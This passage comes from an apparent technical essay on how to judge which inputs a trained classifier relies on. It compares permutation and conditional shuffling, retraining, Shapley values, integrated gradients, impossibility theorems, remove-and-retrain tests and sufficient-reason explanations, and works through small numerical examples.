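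Researchers can also check whether extrapolation is a problem before choosing a remedy, using a statistical test proposed in *TRIP* (2025). In the paper's simulations, correlated inputs scored much higher under ordinary shuffling than under conditional shuffling, while independent inputs scored similarly under both.

### Testing the remedies

Borgonovo and colleagues compared three improved versions of these remedies. The first addresses the problem with residuals by converting each input to a normal scale by rank, so that, for example, the value at the 10th percentile becomes the 10th percentile of a normal distribution. It then exchanges the residuals on this scale and converts the results back, which keeps them within the observed range. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if the converted inputs are jointly normal. The second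 version generates knockoffs on the same normal scale. The third consists of two scores based on local effects, the average squared change in output and the average squared slope.

They tested all three on Hooker and Mentch's ten-input formula, again with 2,000 cases and 50 repetitions. First they calculated the scores that a model identical to the true formula should get from conditional shuffling:

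| Inputs | Weight | Correct score, all inputs independent | Correct score, X₁ and X₂ correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂ | 1 | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| X₃, X₄, X₅ | 1 | 0.167 | 0.176 |
| X₆ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X₇ | 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.044 |
| X₈ | 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.112 |
| X₉ | 1.2 | 0.240 | 0.253 |
| X₁₀ | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.395 |

(The slightly higher figures for X₃ to X₁₀ in the last column are presumably simulation error, because those inputs are independent in both versions.)

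The correct ranking is therefore different for conditional shuffling. Hooker and Mentch called X₁ and X₂ overrated because they ranked above other inputs with a weight of 1. In the last column, they rank below X₇, which has half their weight. This ranking correctly reflects how much information each provides that no other input does, but it would be a poor description of the formula.

When X₁ and X₂ were correlated, ordinary shuffling inflated their scores in the random forests. In the linear models and neural networks, their scores were about the same as when the two inputs were independent. The neural network result differs from Hooker and Mentch's, so the overrating may depend on how researchers train the networks. Both restricted methods, residuals and knockoffs, came close to the last column for linear models and neural networks, and varied more for random forests. The local-effect score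 based on changes in output was far from the correct values. The one based on slopes rated X₁ and X₂ equal to X₃, X₄ and X₅, which matches the weights in the formula.

The differences were much larger on a real dataset with 506 records of house values in the Boston area. Borgonovo and colleagues trained a linear model that also included products of pairs of inputs. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised its average squared error by about 220. Predicting the average house value for every record would have given an error of only about 84, the variance of the values, so the model's predictions on the shuffled records were very wrong. With their residual method, the error rose by 0.72, and the most important inputs became the tax rate and access to highways.

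Their knockoff method gave 54 for the same input, 75 times the residual method's result. In theory the two should agree if the converted inputs are jointly normal, so either they are not or at least one estimate is poor. A researcher who replaces ordinary shuffling with a conditional method still needs to check the altered cases. Borgonovo and colleagues do this by plotting the model's predictions before and after the cases are altered. Many predictions lay far outside the usual range after ordinary shuffling, but this mostly disappeared with the residual method.

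### Identical copies under conditional shuffling

Conditional shuffling keeps the original model, but it can miss an input that the model uses exclusively. In the earlier example with two copies of a coin reading, f1 always outputs X₁ and f2 always outputs X₂. To shuffle X₁ conditionally, a researcher exchanges its values only among cases with the same X₂. All those cases also have the same X₁, so the exchange changes nothing:

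| Loss of accuracy | f1 | f2 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ shuffled among all cases | 30 points | 0 |
| X₁ shuffled among cases with the same X₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Retrained without X₁ | 0 | 0 |
| Both copies shuffled together | 30 points | 30 points |

Only ordinary shuffling of one copy distinguishes the two classifiers, because it creates cases where the copies disagree. Conditional shuffling avoids those cases.

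Near-copies cause the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose a least-squares model gives one of two correlated inputs a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0, and both inputs have a variance of 1. The scores for the input with a weight of 1 are:

| Correlation | Ordinary shuffling | Conditional shuffling | Retraining without it | Zhu and Apley's local-effect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
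| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The model is the same in every row. As the correlation rises, the scores from conditional shuffling and retraining both fall, and the shuffling score is always twice the retraining score. It is twice as large because a shuffled value adds its own error, whereas a retrained model uses the best estimate of the missing value. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) shows more generally that, for squared error, retraining and conditional resampling measure the same thing apart from this factor.

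Conditional shuffling therefore has much in common with retraining, though it involves only one model. If a score above zero is not due to chance or a poor estimate of how the inputs are related, it shows that the model uses the input and that the input carries information the others lack. A score of zero could mean either that the model ignores the input or that the other inputs duplicate it.

### The dispute over retraining

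Hooker and Mentch advise against ordinary shuffling. They recommend removing the input and retraining, shuffling conditionally, or imitating the model with a simpler, more readable one. Hooker and colleagues later called a combination of two remedies "essentially the gold standard". This combination involves replacing the input with values generated from the other inputs, then training a new model on the result.

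They prefer the combination because retraining can also mislead. In one simulation, they added noise inputs that were correlated with the real ones but carried no further information about the outcome. They then compared a model trained with the noise inputs to one trained on shuffled versions of them. The difference should have been significant only 5% of the time, but in many settings it was significant far more often. When they generated the replacements from the real inputs instead of shuffling, the rate was close to 5%. They warn that removing the inputs can cause the same problem.

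Fisher and colleagues object that retraining compares two models instead of describing one, and their objection applies to any remedy that trains a new model. Zhu and Apley also want a score that depends only on the fitted model and the data. They agree that extrapolation makes ordinary shuffling unreliable, but they consider it just as serious that the recommended alternatives score correlated inputs too low.

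The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they are asking different questions. Hooker and colleagues treat an importance score as an estimate of what the same calculation would give for the true relationship between inputs and outcome. They distinguish this from a "model audit", which takes a trained model as given and summarises its behaviour. Fisher and colleagues mainly want to know how prediction models behave. They also proposed conditional model reliance, and one of them, Cynthia Rudin, co-authored Borgonovo and colleagues' paper against unrestricted shuffling.

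Retraining or conditional shuffling is appropriate for questions about information in the data, such as whether a gene adds any information that the other genes don't provide.

An auditor needs to know how an existing classifier uses an input. Suppose a lender's classifier uses applicants' race, and other inputs predict race almost perfectly. Retraining without race would hardly change the accuracy, and conditional shuffling would give race a score near zero. Changing only the recorded race and rerunning the same classifier would show that its decisions depend on race. Some of the altered records may be unusual, so the auditor should check how much they differ from real ones, but avoiding all unusual records would hide the dependence.

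Ordinary shuffling is also useful when inputs that normally agree might stop agreeing. If the file that supplies X₁ to f1 becomes corrupted, the classifier receives the combinations that Hooker and Mentch call unrealistic, and its accuracy falls to 50%. A retrained model could use X₂ instead, but accuracy stays at 50% until someone retrains it.

In the star catalogue, the small loss after retraining without redshift is roughly what astronomers should expect if they train a new classifier for a similar survey that lacks redshifts. The much larger loss after shuffling redshift is closer to what would happen if the redshifts became scrambled while the old classifier was still in use.

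## Can attribution scores settle which inputs matter?

Shuffling an input measures how much a classifier's performance over many cases depends on it. Someone turned down for a loan wants to know which inputs led the bank's model to that one decision. Attribution methods address this question by dividing the model's output for a single case among the inputs, giving each a score. Averaging the size of these scores over many cases also ranks the inputs for the whole model.

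### Shapley values

The best-known scores come from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a game among players who had earned them together. For a classifier, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the output for this case and the average output. Let v(S) be the output to expect when only the inputs in the set S are known. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

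φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The weights make φᵢ the average change when input i becomes known, over all the orders in which the inputs could become known. With two inputs there are only two orders:

φ₁ = ½ × [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ × [v(1 and 2) − v(2)]

Suppose a model gives the average patient a 20% risk of a disease and gives one patient 90%. Knowing only her age would raise the estimate from 20% to 50%, and knowing only her blood pressure would raise it from 20% to 30%. Age therefore adds 30 points if it is considered first and 60 if it is considered second, and its score is the average, 45 points. Blood pressure adds 10 points if first and 40 if second, so its score is 25 points. The two scores add up to the 70-point difference between her risk and the average patient's.

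### Filling in the absent inputs

A trained classifier can't run with an input missing, so v(S) needs a rule for filling in the absent ones. There are two common rules:

- Marginal fill-in draws the absent values from their overall distribution, regardless of the known inputs. Many papers call it "interventional".
- Conditional fill-in draws them from their distribution given the known inputs. Many papers call it "observational".

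The rules agree when the inputs are independent but can give very different answers when inputs overlap. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows this with a model that outputs X₁ while X₂ is an identical copy. This is the classifier f1 from the coin example. When both readings are 1, the model outputs 1, compared with its average output of 0.5 across all cases.

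| Known inputs | Expected output, marginal fill-in | Expected output, conditional fill-in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. With marginal fill-in, knowing X₂ doesn't help, because the program still draws X₁ at random. With conditional fill-in, knowing that X₂ is 1 implies that X₁ is 1 too. The Shapley values are therefore:

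- Marginal: φ₁ = ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.5, and φ₂ = ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0.
- Conditional: φ₁ = ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0 = 0.25, and φ₂ = ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0 = 0.25.

For f2, which always outputs X₂, the marginal scores swap to 0 and 0.5, while the conditional scores stay at 0.25 each. Conditional scores can never separate f1 from f2, because these scores depend only on the outputs for cases that occur, and the two classifiers agree on all of them. Conditional shuffling and retraining have the same limitation.

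An older use of Shapley values trains a new model on each set of inputs S and sets v(S) to that model's performance. In the coin example, v would be 50% with no inputs and 80% with either copy or both, so each copy would get 15 percentage points regardless of which classifier we were asking about.

### True to the model or true to the data?

The software package SHAP made these scores popular. Its developers, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, defined the scores with conditional fill-in in 2017 but used marginal fill-in as an approximation because it is far easier to compute. Other researchers then worked on better approximations of the conditional version.

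Janzing and colleagues argue that this was a mistake and that the "approximation" was right. They distinguish a property of the real world, such as a person's income, from the number entered into the program. The entered numbers cause the program's output, regardless of how the real properties affect one another. To find the effect of one number, a researcher should set it and draw the others from their usual distribution, which is marginal fill-in.

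Their experiments add little to this argument. For linear models, they defined an input's "true" contribution as its weight times its distance from the average, and the marginal scores came closer to this than the other kind did. But that formula is the marginal Shapley value, so they had defined the marginal scores as correct.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think each rule has its use. One of their examples is the model X₁ + 2X₂ + 3X₃, where each input averages 0 and is set to 1. The marginal scores are 1, 2 and 3, the same as the weights. If X₂ and X₃ are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the conditional scores are 1, 2.45 and 2.55, because correlated inputs share credit.

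Conditional scores can even give credit to a variable that isn't in the model. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using data on 25,535 Americans. They calculated conditional scores for these four inputs and for body mass index, which the model never received. Body mass index got a share of the credit, and the shares of the other inputs shrank. The researchers suggest that this could help detect bias, for example when a model without access to race produces outputs that correlate with race through other inputs. That is a sensible use, but a variable can get credit just by correlating with the output, so the score doesn't show that the model uses it.

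They also tested each rule on a task that should suit it. In the first test, they trained a model to predict which borrowers would default, then set each applicant's highest-scoring inputs to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much more when they chose the inputs by marginal score. This was guaranteed to some extent, because in a linear model an input's marginal score is how much the prediction changes when that input is set to its average.

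The second task used an artificial drug response generated from 40 of 1,000 genes. Here, ranking a lasso model's inputs by conditional score recovered more of the 40 genes than ranking them by marginal score, because conditional scores give credit to correlated genes that the lasso dropped. But marginal scores worked about as well when the model was an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated inputs much as ridge regression does. Training the elastic net and ranking its inputs took seconds, while preparing to compute the conditional scores took six hours.

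"True to the model" corresponds roughly to claim (c), about what the full model uses, and "true to the data" to claim (b), about where the information is. Chen and colleagues consider the first the right aim for most explanations of a model, and current software mostly follows it. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used tools such as TreeSHAP default to marginal fill-in. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists recommendations on both sides. Kjersti Aas and colleagues, for example, prefer conditional fill-in for managing financial risk.

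### The costs of each choice

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a catch-22. Conditional fill-in requires a model of how every set of inputs relates to the rest, and its scores depend on which inputs someone lists. In the coin example, adding a third copy of the reading lowers the conditional score of X₁ from 0.25 to 0.17. With ten copies it would be 0.05, even though f1 would still use only X₁. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore reach different results if only one lists a proxy for a protected characteristic as a separate input.

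Marginal fill-in avoids this but, like ordinary shuffling, runs the model on combinations that never occur. The scores therefore depend on how the model extrapolates, and they can be manipulated. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Dylan Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real cases but not on the artificial ones that SHAP generates, so the SHAP scores made the models look fair.

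Restricting the method to realistic cases would prevent this trick, but it can also give different models identical scores. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, study classifiers that detect attacks from records of network traffic. Ordinary attribution methods feed these classifiers impossible records, such as ones whose average packet is longer than their longest. They prove that if a method stays within a set of permitted records, two models that respond identically on that set get identical scores. They regard this as an advantage, because behaviour on impossible traffic no longer affects the explanation. But if the rules for the coin data required both readings to agree, f1 and f2 would also get identical scores by the same theorem.

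Requiring consistency can have a similar effect. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reliability index that, among other things, rewards methods for giving consistent scores to redundant inputs, such as the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. SHAP and other popular methods often did badly on the index. Stability is useful, but a method that scored both copies of the coin reading alike would be wrong about both f1 and f2. Sengupta and colleagues say that their index complements tests of whether an explanation is correct.

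### What a score says about one case

Even when inputs are independent and both rules agree, a Shapley value can be a poor guide to how changing an input would affect the output. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies independent inputs, each with mean zero. The inputs always get equal scores. If X₁ is 10 and X₂ is 0.1, the output is 1 and each input gets 0.5. Yet adding 0.1 to X₂ would double the output, while adding 0.1 to X₁ would raise it by only 1%.

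Another complaint is that inputs with no bearing on the result can get credit for it. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of two fair coin tosses is heads. If the first toss is heads and the second is tails, the first settles the output by itself. But the Shapley values are 0.375 for the first toss and −0.125 for the second. The second toss gets a nonzero value because it would have mattered if the first had been unknown. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls an input irrelevant to a case if it appears in no minimal set of input values that guarantees the output. The paper proves that, for some functions with yes-or-no inputs, an irrelevant input gets a higher Shapley value than a relevant one.

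Scores for neural networks often use gradients instead. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. It can be close to zero for an input that matters, for example when the network is already so confident that small changes make no difference. Integrated gradients address this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual case x:

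scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ on the line from x′ to x

These scores also add up to the difference between the outputs for the case and the baseline. For f1, when both readings go from 0 to 1, the scores are correctly 1 and 0. But they can miss inputs whose effects cancel. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* gives the example (X₁ − X₂)². The inputs are equal everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both score zero, although changing either one alone from 1 to 0 would raise the output from 0 to 1.

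### Impossibility results

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such failures are unavoidable for a large family of methods, those that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over a set of baseline cases. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

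With a single input, completeness already determines the score, so the problem is easy to see. Suppose the input is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the case to explain has a value of 0.75. Three models could give these outputs:

| Model | Output when x is below 0.5 | Output when x is above 0.5 | Average output | Output at 0.75 | Score | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
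| A | x | x | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Rises |
| B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | No change |
| C | 0.25 | 1.5 − x | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Falls |

An attribution score alone does not show whether a higher input value would help, hurt or do nothing. The score compares the output with an average over distant cases, and the model's behaviour in those cases can offset any behaviour nearby.

The general theorem makes two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around the case, and some of the baseline cases lie outside the range of changes in question. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the case with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Reasonably large neural networks meet this condition. Now consider any test that uses only the scores to decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as "the output changes with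 this input" and "it doesn't". Let its sensitivity be the lowest probability that it detects the change in any model that has it, and its specificity the lowest probability that it reports no change in any model without it. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 50% for each, so no such test can guarantee better results than guessing.

This describes the worst case, and the models people actually train might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets. To check the scores against the networks' behaviour, they changed one input by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing at showing whether raising an input would raise the output, and at identifying which inputs the output was most sensitive to. Simpler methods based on small changes around the case being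 explained sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on individual image pixels.

The theorem does not cover every case. In linear models, an input has the same effect everywhere, so these methods identify it correctly. The plain gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to a small enough change. It doesn't show how the output responds to larger changes, which is one reason Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, count gradients as uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of defining the question exactly, then running the model many times with the input changed and recording what happens.

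Even given the theorem, a clearly non-zero marginal Shapley value shows that a model uses the input somewhere, as is true of all three models in the table. This is because an input the model never uses has a value of zero in every case. But a zero in one case doesn't show that the model ignores the input, because effects can cancel.

Overlapping inputs lead to further impossibility results. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that separate scores for each input can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, whereas scores for whole groups can work. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete (ordering every pair of inputs) at once. In the coin example, a faithful ranking puts X₁ first for f1 and X₂ first for f2, so it changes if retraining produces the other classifier.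 A ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one classifier or leave the two inputs tied.

According to the same paper, the ratio between the scores of two inputs with correlation ρ can grow as 1/(1 − ρ²) in gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees. At a correlation of 0.95, that is a factor of about 10, even if the two inputs are equally good predictors. This is a serious problem for a scientist who wants a ranking that holds for the data in general. It matters less for claim (c), which is about one trained model and doesn't require the ranking to stay the same after retraining.

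### Remove and retrain

Since attribution methods disagree, researchers need a way to check them. An obvious test is to delete the inputs with the highest scores and see how much worse the classifier does. But deleting pixels produces images unlike any the classifier has seen, and these could lower its accuracy whichever pixels are missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed retraining to solve this. (Sara Hooker, the first author, is not the Hooker who criticised shuffling with Mentch.) Their test, remove-and-retrain or ROAR, has four steps:

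1. Use the original network to score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a set share of the pixels, those with the highest scores, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and test it on the altered test images.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of a network trained after the removal of random pixels. The more accuracy falls, the better the attribution method is supposed to be.

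On three large image collections, removing the pixels chosen by plain gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy no more than removing random pixels did, and usually less. Only methods that combined many noisy copies of the scores in particular ways did clearly better than random selection.

In the same experiment, a ResNet-50 network was 76.7% accurate on whole ImageNet photographs. After the researchers removed a random 90% of the pixels, the same network was 0.5% accurate, while a network retrained on the remaining tenth reached 63.5%. They concluded that "a small subset of features are sufficient for the actual decision making". The figures support this for the retrained network. But the original network, whose decisions the scores were supposed to explain, got almost every image wrong when given the same pixels, partly because it had never seen images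 with so much missing.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the test evaluates a different model from the one that produced the scores. If accuracy falls, they infer that the original network probably used some of the removed pixels. This is good reasoning, because if the original network had ignored all of them, its own accuracy would show that a network can do without them, and a well-trained new network should have matched it. If accuracy doesn't fall, they say, either the original network didn't use the removed pixels or the remaining ones contain the same information.

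Redundancy can therefore make correct scores fail the test. For f1, a perfect method gives X₁ all the credit, yet a classifier retrained without X₁ is as accurate as before. A method that gave all the credit to a random number would get the same result. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing more inputs until accuracy drops suddenly, which happens when the last substitute is gone. This can show that a group of inputs is redundant, but not which of them the original model used.

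In images, neighbouring pixels can often substitute for one another. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, removing the 70% of pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients did not lower the accuracy of retrained networks. The scores may have been poor, or the new networks may have recovered the missing information from neighbouring pixels that remained.

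If the remaining pixels can substitute for removed ones, a method should score better when it removes solid patches instead of scattered pixels. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found this on three image collections in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. Processing the attribution scores without using the model or the data, for example by blurring them, can't add information about the model, yet it often improved the test result. A better result therefore doesn't by itself show that a method describes the model better.

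Removing pixels can also reveal the correct class. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as an additional cue. The networks that Carter and colleagues trained on 5% of the pixels had the same problem.

### Keep and retrain

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* identifies another way information survives removal. Attribution scores can be negative. In a picture of a 7, the pixels in the stroke that would also fit a 1 may count against "7" and get negative scores, so they stay in place when the highest-scoring pixels are removed first. In pictures of a 1, the pixels in the same stroke have positive scores and are removed. The stroke then appears only in pictures of a 7, and a new network can learn to use it as a sign of a 7.

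The paper's main remedy is to reverse the test by keeping the pixels with the highest scores, removing the rest and retraining. A good method should now lead to high accuracy. To save time and stay closer to the original model, the paper also proposes retraining only the network's last layer, with a tenth of the data. These are the results for integrated gradients on handwritten digits (MNIST) and two collections of photographs:

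| Pixels available | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, original network | 99.0% | 94.4% | 80.9% |
| Top tenth, retrained | 99.0% | 83.9% | 72.0% |
| Bottom tenth, retrained | 97.0% | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| Random tenth, retrained | 78.6% | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Top tenth, last layer retrained | 96.5% | 31.6% | 36.3% |
| Random tenth, last layer retrained | 32.9% | 19.1% | 15.3% |

On MNIST, keeping the top tenth gives accuracy parity, with a difference of 0.05 points. The paper takes high accuracy after this procedure as a sign that the method found the pixels that influenced the original network. This is the step from claim (a) to claim (c) again, with an attribution method choosing the inputs. It fails because the bottom tenth (third row), which has no pixels in common with the top tenth, comes within about 2 points of the original accuracy. This leads to the same contradiction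 as two matching sets of random genes.

Keeping the top inputs fails in the opposite way from removing them. If a method wrongly gave X₂ all the credit for f1's output, a classifier retrained on X₂ would reach 80% accuracy, and the method would get a perfect score. Keeping the top pixels can also reveal the label, as removing them can, because a stroke that is kept only in pictures of a 1 identifies a 1.

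The paper supports the reversed test by noting that the test ranks integrated gradients above two simpler gradient methods, as theory predicts. But if we already rely on theory to decide which method is better, the test's agreement with it can't be independent evidence that the test works. In the paper's larger experiments, integrated gradients did no better than random scores on SwinT, a transformer that classifies photographs.

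Retraining only the last layer is better than training a new network, because the new layer can use only what the original network's other layers extract. If those layers extract X₁ but not X₂, the classifier does no better than chance when given X₂ alone, which shows that an attribution favoring X₂ is wrong. On CIFAR-10, a new network given only the top-ranked tenth of pixels classified 84% of images correctly, but the original network with a new last layer managed only 32%. Part of this gap arises because the original layers weren't trained on blanked-out images, but much of the 84% must reflect what the new network learned in training. Retraining the last layer can still mislead, because the earlier layers may extract a cue that the original last layer didn't use but a new one could.

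### Pruning by rank

El-Mahmoud and colleagues provide a practical example of keeping the top inputs. They ranked the inputs of intrusion detectors by their average scores on 5,000 records, then discarded the lowest-ranked ones until a small random forest began to lose performance. On the inputs that remained, they trained four kinds of classifier: two neural networks, a random forest and a support vector machine. With their versions of SHAP and integrated gradients, applied to a neural network, the results were:

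| How they reduced the inputs | Share of inputs removed | Median change in F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP ranking | 85.3% | −0.68 points |
| Integrated gradients ranking | 90.5% | −0.89 points |
| Four conventional methods | 80.6% | −0.69 to −0.87 points |

(As in the star catalogue study, the F1 score reflects both missed cases and false alarms, but here larger classes count for more.)

This is a good result for someone who wants a smaller detector, because it confirms that about a tenth to a seventh of the inputs are enough for nearly the same performance and that the rankings are a useful way to choose them. The rankings have a modest advantage over conventional methods, which removed fewer inputs for a similar loss in performance.

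The result doesn't confirm that the rankings describe the network that produced them. The conventional methods, which include a chi-squared test and correlations with the label, don't use that network, and they did almost as well. The classifiers that kept their performance were new, and two of the four were not neural networks. The attribution methods also produced very different rankings. Across all pairs of models and methods, the rankings had an average correlation of only 0.26 to 0.31, depending on the dataset. For one neural network, the rankings from SHAP and from LIME, another common method, had a correlation of −0.14, so inputs that ranked high in one tended to rank slightly lower in the other. Rankings this different can't all describe the same network correctly, but because the inputs are so redundant, several of the rankings could still produce a good small detector. El-Mahmoud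 and colleagues therefore treat performance after pruning as separate from how well a ranking matches the model.

The same distinction applies to the kidney-stone study. Its Shapley values were evidence about the full network, and the quality of that evidence depends on how the software filled in the absent inputs. The reduced network's accuracy did not test whether those values described the full network correctly.

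## What evidence would show that a classifier relies on two inputs?

If a trained classifier with twenty inputs relies on only two of them, its output should stay the same when those two keep their values and the other eighteen change in any way. Changing either of the two should sometimes change the output. Both predictions can be tested on that classifier alone, without measuring its accuracy.

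### Sufficient reasons

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, give the first prediction a formal version. A set of inputs S is a sufficient reason for the classifier's output on a case x if

f(x_S, z_R) = f(x) for every z

Here R is all the other inputs, and (x_S, z_R) is a case that takes its values for S from x and its values for R from another case z. Many researchers call such a set an abductive explanation, usually only if it is minimal, meaning that it stops being sufficient if any input is left out.

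For example, a lender's decision tree has five yes-or-no inputs. It first checks whether the applicant has missed a payment and approves the loan if not. Otherwise it checks for a guarantor and approves the loan only if there is one. It never checks the other three inputs, which are about the applicant's job, home and savings.

| Missed payment | Guarantor | Decision | Minimal sufficient reasons |
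|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Approve | No missed payment |
| No | Yes | Approve | No missed payment; or a guarantor |
| Yes | Yes | Approve | A guarantor |
| Yes | No | Refuse | A missed payment and no guarantor, together |

For the applicant in the second row, either of two inputs is enough on its own to determine the decision. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) describes minimality as the condition that picks out the inputs a model actually relies on. That is too strong, because both of these inputs meet the condition. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) notes that a decision can have a very large number of sufficient reasons. If a classifier takes a majority vote of 19 yes-or-no inputs and all of them are "yes", any ten are a minimal sufficient reason, so there are 92,378 such reasons.

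A classifier as a whole relies on only two inputs only if the same two are sufficient for every decision. Finding two sufficient inputs for each decision separately is not enough. In a majority vote of three inputs, at least two always agree, and those two are sufficient for that decision, but the classifier still uses all three.

Bassan and colleagues prove that exactly one minimal set of inputs meets this global standard of being sufficient for all cases, provided that every combination of values is possible. Each input in the set is indispensable for some case, and the inputs outside it never affect the output. For the lender's tree, the set consists of missed payments and the guarantor. A simple procedure finds the set by starting with all the inputs and dropping each one in turn if the rest still determine every output. The order of removal doesn't change the resulting set, although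 it can when the inputs only have to be sufficient for a single decision.

### The cost of checking

How hard this is depends on the type of classifier. In the table, "fast" means the running time grows moderately with the size of the problem, and "hard" means every known algorithm can take exponentially long in the worst case.

| Task | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
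| Check a given set for one case | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Check a given set for all cases | Fast | Hard | Hard |
| Find the smallest set for one case | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| Find the smallest set for all cases | Fast | Hard | Hard |

Anyone can read a linear classifier's weights, but an input with a positive weight may never affect the label. Suppose three yes-or-no inputs have weights of 3, 3 and 1, and the classifier predicts "yes" if the total is at least 2. The first two inputs together contribute 0, 3 or 6. Adding 1 never moves the total across the threshold, so the third input never changes the label. With many inputs, checking this means finding out whether any combination of the others comes close enough to the threshold for the input to change the label, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

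Testing a classifier on every combination of inputs is realistic for small problems. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have 1,048,576 combinations, and a computer can run most classifiers on all of them. Fifty inputs have about a million billion combinations, which is too many to test.

### Which changes count as possible?

Bassan and colleagues allow every combination of values, including ones that never occur. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) allows only combinations that obey known rules, which can make a smaller set of inputs sufficient.

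When inputs overlap, such rules can change which inputs are sufficient. In the coin example, X1 and X2 are copies of the same reading, f1 always outputs X1, and f2 always outputs X2. If every combination of values is possible, the only sufficient input for f1 is X1. If a rule requires the readings to agree, fixing X2 also fixes X1, so X2 alone is sufficient for f1 too. Both classifiers then have the same two minimal sufficient sets, {X1} and {X2}, instead of one each.

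*Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) uses a looser standard. The output only has to stay the same with high probability when the other inputs are drawn from their distribution given the fixed ones. An input that the classifier never uses can meet this standard. Suppose a classifier outputs the sign of X2, and X1 and X2 are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.95. If X1 is 1, X2 is positive with a probability of 99.9%, so fixing X1 at 1 almost guarantees the output even though the classifier ignores X1.

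A classifier's output can stay the same when the other inputs vary realistically but change when they take unrealistic values, so a claim about reliance should state which changes it covers.

### With only the outputs

Outsiders often have a table of cases and outputs but can't run the classifier, as with COMPAS. They can still improve on the accuracy comparison by training a small model to predict the classifier's outputs instead of the true labels, then counting the cases on which the model and the classifier agree.

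This removes the noise in the labels. In the earlier example, that noise left an accuracy gap of only 3 points between two classifiers that disagreed on 10.1% of cases. As with accuracy, the baseline is a model that always gives the most common answer. Matching the classifier's numerical scores is a harder test than matching its labels.

Low agreement may only mean that the small model was too simple. A more direct check, which needs no model, is to look for two cases that have identical values on the two chosen inputs but get different outputs from the classifier. One such pair refutes the strict claim that the classifier uses only those two inputs, as long as the classifier has no random component and the table contains the exact values it received. If an age was rounded or a criminal record was later corrected, two cases could look identical in the table even though the classifier received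 different values.

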